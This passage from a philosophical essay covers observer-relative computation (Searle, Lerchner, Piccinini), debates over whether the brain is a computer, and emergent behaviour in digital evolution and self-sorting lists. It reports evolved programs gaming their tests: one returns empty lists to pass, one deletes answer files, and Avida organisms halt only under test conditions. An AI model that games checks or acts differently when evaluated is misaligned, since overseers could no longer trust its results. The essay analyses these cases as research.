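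Whether the gate computes AND or OR depends on its surroundings. If the adding circuit is inside a calculator, pressing 1 and 2 makes the display show 3. The ordinary code fits the keys and the display, while the swapped code doesn't. But if the gate is lying unconnected on a bench, it has no larger job that could favour AND over OR. In that case, the best answer is that its output is high only when both inputs are high, and that "AND" and "OR" are two ways of writing this down. Piccinini's account therefore answers the wall and rock examples in every setting, but the gate example only when the gate is part of something larger.

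A calculator's function, however, comes from the people who make and use it. Bishop imagines an artist using a chess program to control a strip of coloured lights, with each lamp's colour depending on the piece on a particular square. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. People's use does determine what the program is for, but if the program finds its moves by searching the positions that could follow, it does so whether the result moves a piece or changes a lamp.

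### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind presents the most widely discussed recent version of Searle's argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that symbolic computation is a description that depends on a "mapmaker", a conscious agent who divides continuous physical changes into a limited set of meaningful states. He calls it a fallacy to treat this description as a physical process that could produce consciousness. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), people downloaded the paper more than 28,000 times within six weeks, and Lerchner stated that its findings did not reflect his employer's views.

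Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle into one of a few stable voltages on its own, but he thinks only a mapmaker can assign those voltages to symbols. In the mapping *f*, the physical states belong to the machine, but the abstract states are concepts in somebody's mind. He thinks that computation needs concepts and that concepts come from conscious experience, so he concludes that computation can't have produced consciousness.

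Lerchner also argues against Piccinini. A device that steps through a series of voltages could be playing a tune, playing it backwards or recording share prices, and the voltages don't determine which. Lerchner concludes that a mechanism alone does not determine which computation it carries out. But Piccinini's digits can be the same whether they represent a tune or share prices, and he doesn't claim that the mechanism determines what they represent.

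Lerchner also says that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. In a working circuit, however, the next gate gives the same output for both, so the mapmaker doesn't have to group them. Müller similarly thinks that digital states can be identified without an observer, but agrees that one physical process can carry out two different computations.

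The main weakness in Lerchner's argument is the inference that computation needs a describer because describing something as computation needs one. Describing a river as having a delta requires the concept of a delta, but rivers had deltas before there were people. Lerchner would reply that a delta is physical and an abstract state is not. But then he has to show that computing involves more than physical states affecting one another in a certain pattern, and he does this by defining the abstract states as somebody's concepts. Someone who thinks the pattern is enough has no reason to accept that definition.

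### Whether a mechanism still needs an observer

Bishop and Nasuto accept much of what Lerchner says and defend it against mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's. They agree that a good description has to match the causes at work in a mechanism, but they think it remains a description and not the mechanism itself. In their view, somebody must still decide where the system ends, which differences between its states count, and which physical changes correspond to which computational steps.

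Bishop and Nasuto argue that if a silicon chip and a set of water pipes carry out the same computation, they share a kind of organisation, and it takes a mapmaker to say which systems are of that kind. They make the same reply to Ryota Kanai, who objects that "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." But this reasoning would make almost everything depend on an observer. Bacteria and whales are made of very different parts, yet both maintain themselves through metabolism, and Bishop and Nasuto think that metabolism is a fact about an organism whoever describes it. They add that each case of consciousness is identical with some particular physical process, but they still need a general account of which processes qualify.

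Bishop and Nasuto's argument from the gate is better. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski had argued that computation needs no observer, because natural selection can give a mechanism a function that nobody assigned. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection can favour a mechanism for what it does without favouring any one computational description of it.

A crab might have one nerve cell that fires when a shadow passes over, another that fires when the sand shakes, and a third that fires only when both of the others do and sends the crab running to its burrow. If firing counts as 1 and not firing as 0, the third cell computes AND, so the crab runs if there is a shadow and the sand is shaking. If the values are swapped, the cell computes OR, so the crab stays where it is if there is no shadow or the sand is still. These are two ways of stating the same rule, so a crab that follows one is no different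 from a crab that follows the other, and selection can't favour either.

The philosopher Oron Shagrir has described a harder case, in which a gate has three levels. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high as 1, the gate computes AND. If we count medium as 1 too, it computes OR. These readings group the states differently, so they aren't just two notations for the same computation. Suppose the crab's third cell works like this. If the crab's legs move only when the cell's activity is high, the crab runs only when both of the other cells are highly active. If medium activity is enough, it runs when at least one of them is. The connections between the crab's nerves and muscles determine which grouping matters for running, whether or not anyone studies the crab.

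### What this means for intentionality

The arguments of Lerchner and of Bishop and Nasuto are about consciousness, so their conclusions don't apply directly to intentionality. Lerchner grants that a robot with sensors solves part of the symbol grounding problem, because its internal symbols can refer to things outside it. He denies only that this gives the robot an experience of what the symbols mean. Someone who thinks original intentionality requires consciousness could use his argument against machines, but would have to defend that requirement separately.

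If computing is observer-relative, that counts against the claim that running the right program gives a state its original intentionality. A state can't get its meaning from a program independently of observers if it is running that program only because of them. But few of the accounts considered so far need this claim. On Millikan's view, a state gets its content from the history that explains why it was kept. Defenders of the robot reply appeal to causal connections with the world, and those who reserve goals for living things appeal to metabolism. None of these depends on anyone calling the system a computer. In the network that predicted resignations, for example, the voltages that tracked employees' ages would have the same history and effects even if no one described them as a number.

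Searle's argument therefore can't show that a machine's states mean nothing. The same is true of brain states, which he also refused to call computational. His comparison with chairs leaves room for properties that don't depend on an observer, since a tree stump may count as a chair only because people sit on it, but it would be strong enough to hold them even if nobody did.

The same is true of the gate. There are 16 possible functions that take two inputs of 0 or 1 and give an output of 0 or 1. Even with a separate code for each of the gate's three wires, people can make it compute only eight of them. They can't make it compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when the inputs differ. That function gives 1 in two of the four cases, while the gate gives the same output in three cases and the other output in the fourth. To get "exclusive or", someone would have to keep changing the code to suit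 the inputs, as we chose the rock's labels to suit its temperatures. Engineers can use whichever of the eight descriptions is convenient, but a circuit designed on the assumption that the gate computes one of the other eight functions will give wrong answers.

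## Whether the brain works like a computer, and what follows for machines

A brain might not compute, even if a laptop does so regardless of what anyone says about it. Many neuroscientists describe the brain as storing memories and running algorithms, and some of them mean this literally. Others think the field has borrowed the vocabulary of a machine that people happened to invent. Whether the brain is a computer seems to matter for AI, because if it is, at least one computer can think about things, and perhaps others could too.

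### From pipes to programs

People compared the brain and nerves with machines long before there were electronic computers. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes compared nerves with the water pipes that moved statues in royal gardens. He thought that a fluid flowed from the brain through the nerves and swelled the muscles. In the nineteenth century, as telegraph lines spread between cities, Hermann von Helmholtz and other physiologists compared nerves with telegraph wires. The steam engine had its turn too, according to Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*

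The comparison with computers grew out of a theory of neurons. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that each neuron could be thought of as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts. Their model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If two neighbours each send it a 1 when they fire, a threshold of 2 makes it an AND gate, which fires only if both neighbours do, and a threshold of 1 makes it an OR gate, which fires if either does. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such neurons could carry out any logical function.

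John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons in 1945 to describe the design of an electronic computer. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958 after his death, he compared brains and computers more cautiously. A neuron either fires or doesn't, much like a binary digit in a computer, but nerves convey quantities by how often they fire, which is much less precise than a computer's arithmetic. He doubted that the brain's own language looked like mathematics. Later scientists were often less careful, a change that *Metaphors We Live By* (Gomez-Marin, 2022) describes as "computers were like brains, then brains became computers."

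### Whether old comparisons count against this one

A popular argument is that people have always compared the brain with the most impressive machine of their time and have always been wrong, so they are probably wrong to compare it with a computer now. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose work Simon discusses, regard the computer theory of the brain as a fad of this sort.

The argument from failed metaphors relies on a list that includes only failures. People have also compared the heart with a pump and the eye with a camera obscura, a dark room in which light from a small hole forms an upside-down picture. The heart does pump, and the eye does form such a picture, so we now treat these comparisons as plain facts and leave them off the list. The telegraph comparison was also partly right, since nerves carry electrical signals over long distances, although not in the way a wire does.

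The fluid theory failed a test in the 1660s, when Jan Swammerdam put a frog's muscle in a glass tube with a drop of water in the tube's narrow neck. If fluid had flowed in and swelled the muscle, the drop would have risen when the muscle contracted, but it didn't. A similar test of the computer theory is harder to imagine. Its supporters think a computer can be made of almost anything, so no discovery about what neurons are made of would be enough to refute it. They therefore need to say what evidence would refute it.

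### Codes and readers

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks people still describe the brain in computer terms partly because they rarely say what they mean by those terms. In 2019, he published an article questioning whether neurons use a code. The journal printed it with more than 20 replies, which he answered in *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019).

Early in the twentieth century, Edgar Adrian showed that a sensory nerve fires faster when the stimulus is stronger. Neuroscientists often say that the firing rate "encodes" the strength of the stimulus. Brette accepts the correlation but objects to the further claim that the brain decodes the firing rate. An experimenter who can observe both the stimulus and the firing can work out one from the other, but the brain has only the firing. If some other part of the brain reads the code, its response is just more firing, which would seem to need another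 reader. Mirski and Bickhard, two of the commentators, argue that whoever interprets a code must already know what its signals stand for, which is the knowledge the theory was supposed to explain.

Schultz and Gava proposed that a neural code is just the set of rules relating events in the world to the activity of neurons. But cells in the heart also fire faster when someone runs faster, and Schultz and Gava agreed that it would be wrong to say these cells encode running speed. They said this wouldn't be a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette replied that they needed to explain what makes an analysis reasonable.

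Randy Gallistel used animals that navigate by the sun to defend the idea of a neural code. Suppose an animal's food lies on a compass course of 120 degrees. When the sun is at 90 degrees, the animal must keep the sun 30 degrees to its left, and when the sun has moved to 150 degrees, 30 degrees to its right. Gallistel concluded that the brain subtracts one angle from the other, so it must encode them. Brette thinks this mistakes the scientist's way of solving the problem for the animal's. Gallistel's example shows that the animal behaves as if it subtracted. Experimenters could test whether it really does by looking for a brain state that tracks the desired course alone and seeing whether changing that state makes the animal turn.

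Another commentator, Justin Garson, argued that Adrian could hardly have asked his questions without the idea of a code. Brette answered that meteorologists study how air pressure relates to rain without assuming that one encodes the other.

Brette's point about readers is a problem only if the reader has to understand the signal. On Millikan's account, a beaver's tail slap means danger even if the beavers that dive have no theory of what slaps mean. Brette leaves room for a similar account, since he doesn't deny that people represent things. He thinks that processes in the brain, rather than messages between its parts, must explain how they do it. This is a good argument against treating the brain as a set of parts that read each other's messages, but it doesn't show that brain states aren't about anything.

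Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019), a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, made a more practical reply in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* They argued that the idea of a neural code is not enough to guide anyone who wants to build an AI that learns. According to Brette, they thought that the best insights had come from studying control and learning. That may be true, but it concerns how to build machines and leaves open whether brains use codes.

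### Who adjusts the settings

*Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) argues against calling the brain a computer. It defines a computer as anything that can be programmed, and a program as a set of instructions that fully specifies in advance what the machine will do. So anyone who says that the brain is literally a computer has to say what its programs are and who changes them. The brain surgeon Wilder Penfield thought that a mind separate from the brain did the programming, but few neuroscientists would accept that.

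People who think the brain runs a program usually take that program to be the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. In a network like McCulloch and Pitts's, someone can turn an AND gate into an OR gate by changing a threshold from 2 to 1. These settings stay fixed while the network runs, and only the activity of the neurons changes. Brette argues in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* that the brain has no such division between fixed settings and changing activity, because its synapses, like the activity of its neurons, change without anyone outside the brain adjusting them.

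He rejects the idea that evolution programs the brain. Genes specify proteins, not the strengths of particular synapses, and natural selection has no goal for a program to achieve. He also denies that brains program themselves in the required sense. A cat's synapses change as it learns, but it can't rewire itself to play chess. A network of model neurons can carry out any logical function if someone sets it up properly, but this doesn't show that the brain is a computer, because the same is true of a heap of transistors, which isn't one.

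This is a strong argument against calling the brain a general-purpose programmable machine. But something can compute without being programmable, as a pocket calculator does. Brette recognises that most of the debate is about whether the brain computes, not whether it is a computer. He is less consistent about people. In 2022, he allowed that an educated person who follows the steps of long multiplication might trivially be a computer. In 2026, he wrote that no person could be a computer in any literal sense, because people aren't programmable. But people can follow written instructions without understanding what the instructions are for, as Searle imagined himself doing in the Chinese room.

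Brette also doubts that brains run algorithms. An algorithm is a series of elementary steps, and a system can obey laws without following one, as the planets do. The standard equations for a nerve cell's voltage are laws of this kind. A computer can solve them step by step, but the cell doesn't go through those steps. He adds that the comparison with computers is partly circular. In the seventeenth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and we say that a computer has "memory" because people remember things. Comparing human memory with a computer's may therefore explain less than it seems to.

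Brette's book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) extends the argument to engineering in general. Engineers use knowledge to build things for a purpose, while evolution has neither knowledge nor a plan. In his summary, also titled *The brain, in theory*, Brette complains that theorists treat biology as mere "implementation". He prefers to see the brain as a community of living cells that develops and organises itself.

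In *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?", 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Wang Xie discusses the reception of Brette's book. Tim Crane wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that the book argued powerfully that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer. In Nature, Gomez-Marin credited it with shaking up theories that had become obstacles. Wang objects that Brette has no workable alternative. To study a brain, scientists have to divide it into parts they can control and vary, and then it looks like a machine again. That may be a good reason to keep using computational models, but the lack of a better theory doesn't make the current one true.

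Wang's other objection is more important for AI. The computer Brette has in mind is the computer of 1958, with a program, a user and a clear line between hardware and software. In today's large models, training rather than a programmer sets the numbers, a little as experience adjusts synapses. The resemblance is limited, because engineers decide when training stops, the numbers usually stay fixed afterwards, and engineers can overwrite them. Still, some of Brette's reasons for saying that brains aren't computers also apply to how trained networks are formed, so those reasons can't sharply separate brains from machines.

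### Whether the dispute is about words

In 2022, Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap proposed dropping the argument over whether the brain is a computer. As Wang explains, they thought the two sides were using different definitions. The brain meets the computer science definition of a computer, which is a physical device that could in theory compute anything computable. But it clearly isn't a computer in the everyday sense of a manufactured machine that takes inputs and works through them step by step.

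Brette replied that "in theory" hides the problem, because the heap of transistors could in theory compute anything too. But someone with enough paper, time and patience could carry out any program by hand without anyone rewiring her neurons, whereas the loose transistors would first have to be connected. Richards and Lillicrap therefore have a reasonable case that people meet their definition.

However, this tells us very little about how the brain works. A woman can follow a program with pencil and paper, but that doesn't show that she recognises her brother's face by running one. In a commentary on Brette's 2019 article, Jones and Kording pointed out that the words scientists use affect their models, which affect their experiments. A neuroscientist who assumes that recognising a face is a series of steps will look for the steps. No definition can settle whether there are any, because that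 is a question about brains.

### Maley's literal computer

Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, argues that the claim is literally true, and he tries to say what would show it to be false. He thinks that people have defined computers too narrowly by thinking only of digital ones. A slide rule, for example, has two scales on which the distance from 1 to any number is proportional to the number's logarithm. Sliding one scale along the other adds two lengths, which multiplies the numbers:

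log 2 + log 3 = log 6

People computed with slide rules for centuries, although a slide rule can't be programmed and can't compute everything. So Maley doesn't think a computer has to be programmable, as Brette does, or able to compute every computable function, as Richards and Lillicrap do. On his definition, something computes if it meets these conditions:

1. It contains physical representations.
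2. A mechanism in it changes those representations.
3. The mechanism responds to, and changes, only the physical properties that do the representing.

A digital computer might represent 86 as 01010110, with 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. An analog electronic computer might represent it as 86 volts in one part of the circuit. In both machines, changing the voltage in the right way counts as computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer or painting it red doesn't. Maley thinks a lift or a bicycle's gears don't compute either, because their states don't represent anything.

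Maley's biological example is a moth that escapes from bats. The moth's ear produces nerve impulses, or spikes, which come more often as a bat's call gets louder. The moth turns away from the sound at low spike rates, and flies erratically or folds its wings at high rates, when the bat is close. Maley argues that the spike rate represents how loud the sound is or how near the bat is, and that the circuits controlling the wings respond to that rate. If so, the moth's nervous system performs analog computation. He would accept that brains don't compute if they turned out to have no representations, or if their mechanisms responded to properties other than the ones that do the representing.

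Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that the brain's chemistry is too complex to reduce to the yes/no logic that she thinks underlies all computation. But analog computers, such as slide rules, don't use yes/no logic, so her objection applies only to digital computers. Other neuroscientists see computation at many scales in the brain. Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, gives the example of a small circuit in the fly whose wiring appears to add and rotate directions.

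Brette would ask why the moth's spikes represent anything when the heart's faster beat doesn't represent running speed. Maley can't answer this just by saying that representations are nearly orthodox in his field. But a faster heartbeat helps a runner directly, by sending more blood to the muscles, whereas the moth's spikes help it escape the bat only by changing how it flies according to how loud the bat is.

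Even if this answers Brette, it limits what Maley's conclusion can explain. On Maley's definition, a system has to represent things before it can compute, so computing can't be what makes the brain's states about anything. Something else, such as the moth's evolutionary history, has to do that, and the same would be true of a machine.

### Useful simplifications

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who wrote *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), takes a position between Maley's and Brette's. She began her career building computational models of cells in the visual system. *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026) introduces an interview in which she discusses three strategies scientists use to simplify things: comparing them with something familiar, describing them mathematically, and studying their parts separately. The computer model of the brain uses all three. Chirimuuta thinks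 such models are useful because they leave out so much of what goes on in living tissue, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat what they leave in as the brain's real nature.

The mistake can lead to hasty conclusions about machines. If the brain is essentially a computation and its physical form is incidental, it seems to follow that copying the computation would copy the mind. The biologist Matthew Cobb, quoted in Logos Con Carne's *Brains Are Not Computers* (2020), similarly objects that the idea of uploading a mind to another device is "wrong, or at best hopelessly naive".

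A simplified model can still be true, however. A model of the moth that leaves out the chemistry of its neurons could be right that louder calls produce more spikes and that more spikes change its flight. Chirimuuta gives a good reason not to infer from a model's success without the chemistry that the chemistry doesn't matter to thinking, but her point doesn't show that it does matter.

### Computation that depends on living matter

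Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think the chemistry does matter, but they still say that brains compute. They call their view biological computationalism and describe it in an article for SciTechDaily. Its main subject is consciousness, though they also apply it to what they call "mind-like cognition". They think computation in the brain differs from computation in an ordinary digital computer in these ways:

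- It is hybrid. Neurons fire in separate spikes, but the voltages and chemicals around them change continuously, and each affects the other.
- It has no separate levels. Engineers can describe a laptop's software without mentioning its chips, but Milinkovic and Aru think nobody can draw such a line in the brain.
- Its energy supply shapes it. The brain has little energy to spend, and this affects how it learns and what it can represent.

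Some researchers conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". For example, a fever can change what a person thinks, whereas a warm laptop may slow down but gives the same answers to the same sums as long as it keeps working.

But a fever shows only that human thought depends on the state of human tissue, not that all thinking must depend so closely on the material that carries it out. Milinkovic and Aru's point about energy has the same weakness. People kept telegrams short because they paid by the word, but they could have sent the same messages if words had been free. Scarce energy might similarly explain why brains work as they do without being necessary for what they achieve.

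Milinkovic and Aru think that mind-like machines may need new hardware with the features they list, and that making ordinary AI systems bigger may not be enough. They don't claim that only living things can have minds. Their view resembles Searle's comparison of thinking with photosynthesis, but unlike him, they name the physical features that might matter.

### The coping argument

Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence isn't computation at all, whether digital or analog. Simon restates one of their arguments in premises, which in plainer words are:

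1. Some complex systems are impossible to model on a computer accurately enough to rely on.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only if they accurately model some of those complex systems in their surroundings.
4. So brains are not computers.

The weather is a good example for premise 1. The equations are too hard to solve exactly, and a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow until the forecast is useless. Landgrebe and Smith think that people manage without first predicting such systems because their brains and bodies are linked to them and keep responding to them. A baseball fielder, for instance, could try to work out where a high ball will land from its speed, its angle and the wind. Or she could keep adjusting her running so that the ball seems to climb at a steady rate. If she manages that, she will reach the right place to catch it without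 having to calculate where it is.

Simon accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument and says that "cope" is ambiguous. If coping means doing as well as people would with an accurate model, premise 2 is false, because sailors drown in storms that an accurate model would have predicted. If coping means less than that, premise 3 is false, because rough calculations can be good enough. A sailor can decide to stay in harbour without knowing the height of every wave.

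Landgrebe and Smith could look for a meaning in between, on which people do better than rough calculations would allow but worse than an accurate model would. They would then need evidence that people perform at that level. In weather forecasting, at least, computers now do better than people. The fielder is a better example for them, but a robot could use her method too, and it might use a computer to adjust its running.

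A Watt governor controls a steam engine through this kind of link. Its two weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which partly closes a valve and slows the engine down again. Opponents of the computer theory argue that the governor controls the engine without computing. But the angle of the arms depends on the engine's speed, and the valve responds to the angle. If the angle represents the speed, the governor may be an analog computer by Maley's definition. So even if brains are linked to their surroundings in this way, they may still compute.

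Landgrebe and Smith also argue that if brains were computers, it would be possible to copy one faithfully in a computer. They hold that nobody could do this because brains are too complex to model accurately. Simon replies that "copy" could mean a copy of one particular brain or something of the same type. A synthesizer can play piano music without reproducing every vibration of one evening's performance. Similarly, a computer might work as brains do even if it couldn't match exactly what a particular brain will do. And a brain that nobody could match that exactly could still be a computer, since some computer programs are also so sensitive that the smallest error in copying their data changes the result.

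### What follows for machines

Whether the brain is literally a computer and whether a machine could have original intentionality are separate questions. Any combination of answers is consistent, and inferring one answer from the other takes a further premise. People often argue that computers can think because the brain is a computer, or that they can't because it isn't. The first argument fails because two things can both be computers without both having thoughts, just as a mouse and a mushroom are both living things but only the mouse can see. The second fails because things that work differently can have the same ability. A sundial has no clockwork, for example, but clockwork can also tell the time.

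| | A machine could have intentionality of its own | No machine could |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is literally a computer | Whatever makes the brain's states about things, an artificial computer could have it too | The brain's intentionality also depends on something besides computing that no machine could have |
| The brain is not a computer | A state can be about something without working as brain states do, or people could build a machine that does work as they do | Only what the brain does instead of computing can make states about things, and no machine could do it |

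Suppose Maley is right that the moth's nervous system is a computer. If its spikes are about bats because of the moth's evolutionary history, as defenders of teleosemantics would say, then training might give a neural network's states content in a similar way. But if they are about bats only because the moth has to keep itself alive, and no machine could be in that position, then the moth's nervous system is a computer with intentionality, but no artificial computer could have intentionality.

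Even if Brette is right that the brain isn't a computer, training could still give a network's states content, because that depends on how the states came about and not on whether brains work the same way. Searle also refused to call the brain a computer, but he allowed for artificial systems with the brain's causal powers. To rule out every machine, someone who rejects the view that the brain is a computer would have to show both that nothing else could do what the brain does and that nobody could ever build something that does it.

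The word "machine" can mean a digital computer or anything that people build. If Milinkovic and Aru's view of consciousness also holds for intentionality, ordinary digital computers may never have intentionality of their own, but a machine built on different principles might.

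## What computers have done that nobody asked for

Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than he did, and researchers have since reported many other computers doing things nobody had programmed step by step. The cases fit different senses of the five for "not required by a human", from a step that nobody wrote to a final goal that came from no human. Most have two explanations, one that attributes a goal to the machine and a simpler one that doesn't.

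### Digital evolution

A horse breeder who wants faster horses mates the fastest ones. In digital evolution, a computer does something similar with programs or simulated bodies. It copies them, changes some of the copies at random, and makes more copies of those that score best. People use the scoring rule, called a fitness function, to specify what they want to breed.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 stories of experiments whose results surprised the people running them. These first-hand accounts are good evidence that such surprises happen, but weaker evidence of how often, because the collectors chose them from more than 90 submissions.

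In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks and small neural networks that moved their joints. He scored them by their average speed during ten simulated seconds, and hoped they would evolve legs or slither like snakes. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over. Some turned somersaults as they landed, which carried them further. Sims had to change the simulation so that a creature used up the energy of its starting position before the scoring began.

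Some creatures happened to be taller than others. They scored higher when they toppled, by a standard that Sims had set, so the computer made more copies of them. No creature considered walking and decided that falling would be an easier way to travel. Nobody wrote or foresaw the falling, but a tall creature, like a tree, can fall without having a goal.

GenProg, a program that uses the same method to repair faulty software, produced results that look more like cheating. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and because of a flaw in the scoring, it and many others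 then got perfect marks.

Random changes had given the program a command that deleted the files, and the scoring rule rewarded the result. The program did not expect to benefit, whereas a student who destroys an answer key usually does. So this isn't a case of a machine pursuing a sub-goal, though the outcome is the same as if it had been.

Charles Ofria ran an experiment in Avida, a system in which short programs, or "organisms", copy themselves, starting from a hand-written ancestor. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any that had sped up. Copying rates among the organisms levelled off for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop copying when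 they received those inputs, and they copied quickly everywhere else.

He varied the inputs, but organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that had become faster than its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms to animals that play dead in front of a predator. The simplest explanation is only that organisms that happened to stop during the test survived it. But the response spread only because those inputs coincided with the test, so on Millikan's theory the organism's reaction to them could mean that it is being tested, and stopping could have the function of getting it through the test. Ofria didn't choose that function, since it ruined his experiment.

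But having a function is not enough to have a goal. An organism that stopped would keep doing so even if stopping no longer helped, until Ofria removed it. The trick of performing tasks at random came from new mutants, not from old organisms that changed their behavior. Different ways to the same result appeared only in the line of descent, over many generations.

Evolution can produce results the programmer didn't ask for without having a goal of its own, just as natural selection produced camouflage without intending to hide anything. Lehman and colleagues do write that evolution has "its own 'agenda' distinct from the programmer's". Their example is evolved programs that fill up with useless code because the extra code makes a random change less likely to damage the code that matters. But they put "agenda" in quotation marks, and they also say that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality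 of human creativity.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Digital evolution at least keeps the variants that work. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for unrequested behaviour in the much simpler procedures that students learn for putting a list of numbers in order. Michael Levin is a developmental biologist, and the experiment was meant to model how cells arrange themselves into a body. A tadpole's facial features, for example, still move to the correct positions as it becomes a frog, even if someone has scrambled them.

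Normally, one program examines the list and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead treated each number as a "cell" that ran its own rule. They used three rules:

- **Bubble:** a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- **Insertion:** a cell waits until all the cells to its left are in order, and then swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger.
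- **Selection:** a cell has a target position, which is at first the far left. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger. Otherwise, its target moves one place to the right.

Lists of 100 cells sorted themselves under each rule. The team then added defective cells that did not move when their rule required it. The lists whose cells moved themselves ended up with fewer errors than lists that a central program sorted in the ordinary way.

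The lists sometimes became less ordered before they became more ordered. Zhang and colleagues call this "delayed gratification" and measure it with an index that compares the order a list gains after a setback with the order it lost. Under the bubble rule, the average over 100 runs was 0.24 with no defective cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Under the insertion rule, it rose only from 1.1 to 1.19, and under the selection rule there was no clear trend. The team concluded that bubble and insertion cells move backwards more when something is in their way, rather than at random.

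There is a simpler explanation. Suppose a cell would normally move to third place but goes to fourth because a defective cell is stuck in third. This can make the list less ordered until other cells have moved. But the cell has no information about the order of the whole list and gives up nothing for the sake of a later gain. Similarly, someone who gets out of a maze by keeping one hand on the wall will sometimes walk away from the exit without planning to, and will do so more in a maze with more dead ends. The index also rose with the number of defective cells when a central program did the sorting, so the effect doesn't depend on cells that run themselves.

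The team's more surprising result came when they randomly assigned different rules to cells in the same list. No cell could detect which rule its neighbours were following, but cells with the same rule tended to gather partway through the sorting. A clustering score, based on how many cells had neighbours following the same rule, started at 0.5, rose to a peak and fell back to 0.5 when the list was in order. For comparison, the team ran lists in which the cells had two labels but all followed the same rule.

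| Rules in the list | Peak clustering score | Peak with two labels but one rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The scores in the comparison also rose above 0.5, probably because any list's clustering varies by chance over time, and the peak is its highest value. Mixing rules therefore added a modest amount of clustering, though the team found the increase statistically significant.

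Speed explains much of the clustering. Lists sorted by selection needed about 1,100 swaps, while those sorted by bubble or insertion needed nearly 2,500. Cells with the faster rule reach their places first, just as fast walkers leaving a stadium end up together at the front of the crowd without trying to. Zhang and colleagues suggested this explanation and tested it on lists that contained ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, so that clusters could survive the sorting. The clusters lasted in both mixes that included selection, but not in the mix of bubble and insertion, which are about equally fast. Speed doesn't as easily explain the small, temporary clustering in that mix.

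### Levin's interpretation

Zhang and colleagues see the beginnings of "minimal agency" in these results. They count a system as having a goal if it tends to reach some state despite obstacles. By this definition, having its numbers in order is a goal of the list, since it gets there from any starting order and gets close even with defective cells. But people chose that goal when they wrote the rules.

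Nobody chose the clustering, and it doesn't help with the sorting. If it were a goal, it would be a final goal that no human had set. The team writes that the cells act as if they had a strong affinity for one another, and that the clustering aims for a particular score. But a process can settle at a value without aiming for it, as a cup of tea settles at room temperature. To show that the clustering meets the team's own definition, someone would have to break up the clusters and find that the cells formed them again. In the lists without repeated numbers, the sorting itself broke up the clusters, and the cells did nothing to restore them.

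Levin draws the much wider conclusion that it is useful to say plants and AI systems have minds. He told Pillay (2026), for *Why Experts Can't Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind* in TIME, that people suffer from "mind-blindness" and recognise only minds that operate on the same scale as their own. He compares this to how people thought light and magnetism were unrelated before they understood electromagnetism.

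Others Pillay interviewed use the word "mind" more strictly. Godfrey-Smith is willing to say that a single-celled organism has a mind in a minimal sense, but probably not a plant, because a plant has no clearly separate self. The philosopher Carol Cleland prefers to keep the word for conscious things, by which she means things aware of themselves. A list of numbers seems to have neither a clearly separate self nor awareness of itself.

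Some of this disagreement is about words, and Levin is right that experiments are a better guide than assumptions to what simple systems can do. His team also admits that there is "no magic" in the arrays, because everything in them results from the rules. That doesn't count against him, since our brains presumably follow the laws of physics too. But describing the arrays in terms of affinity and gratification doesn't help us predict anything about them that we couldn't predict as well from the rules and their different speeds.

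### Programs that copy themselves

If clustering is too unlike a goal to be a good example, copying might be a better one, since living things do it too. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested whether programs that copy themselves would appear if nobody wrote them and nobody rewarded copying. They started with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. They treated each string as a program in a very simple language in which only 10 of the 256 possible characters are instructions. They then repeated these steps:

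1. Pair up the programs at random and join each pair end to end.
2. Run the joined pair as one program. Its instructions can change characters or copy them from one place to another, so either program may overwrite part of the other.
3. Separate the two halves and put them back in the pool as they now are.

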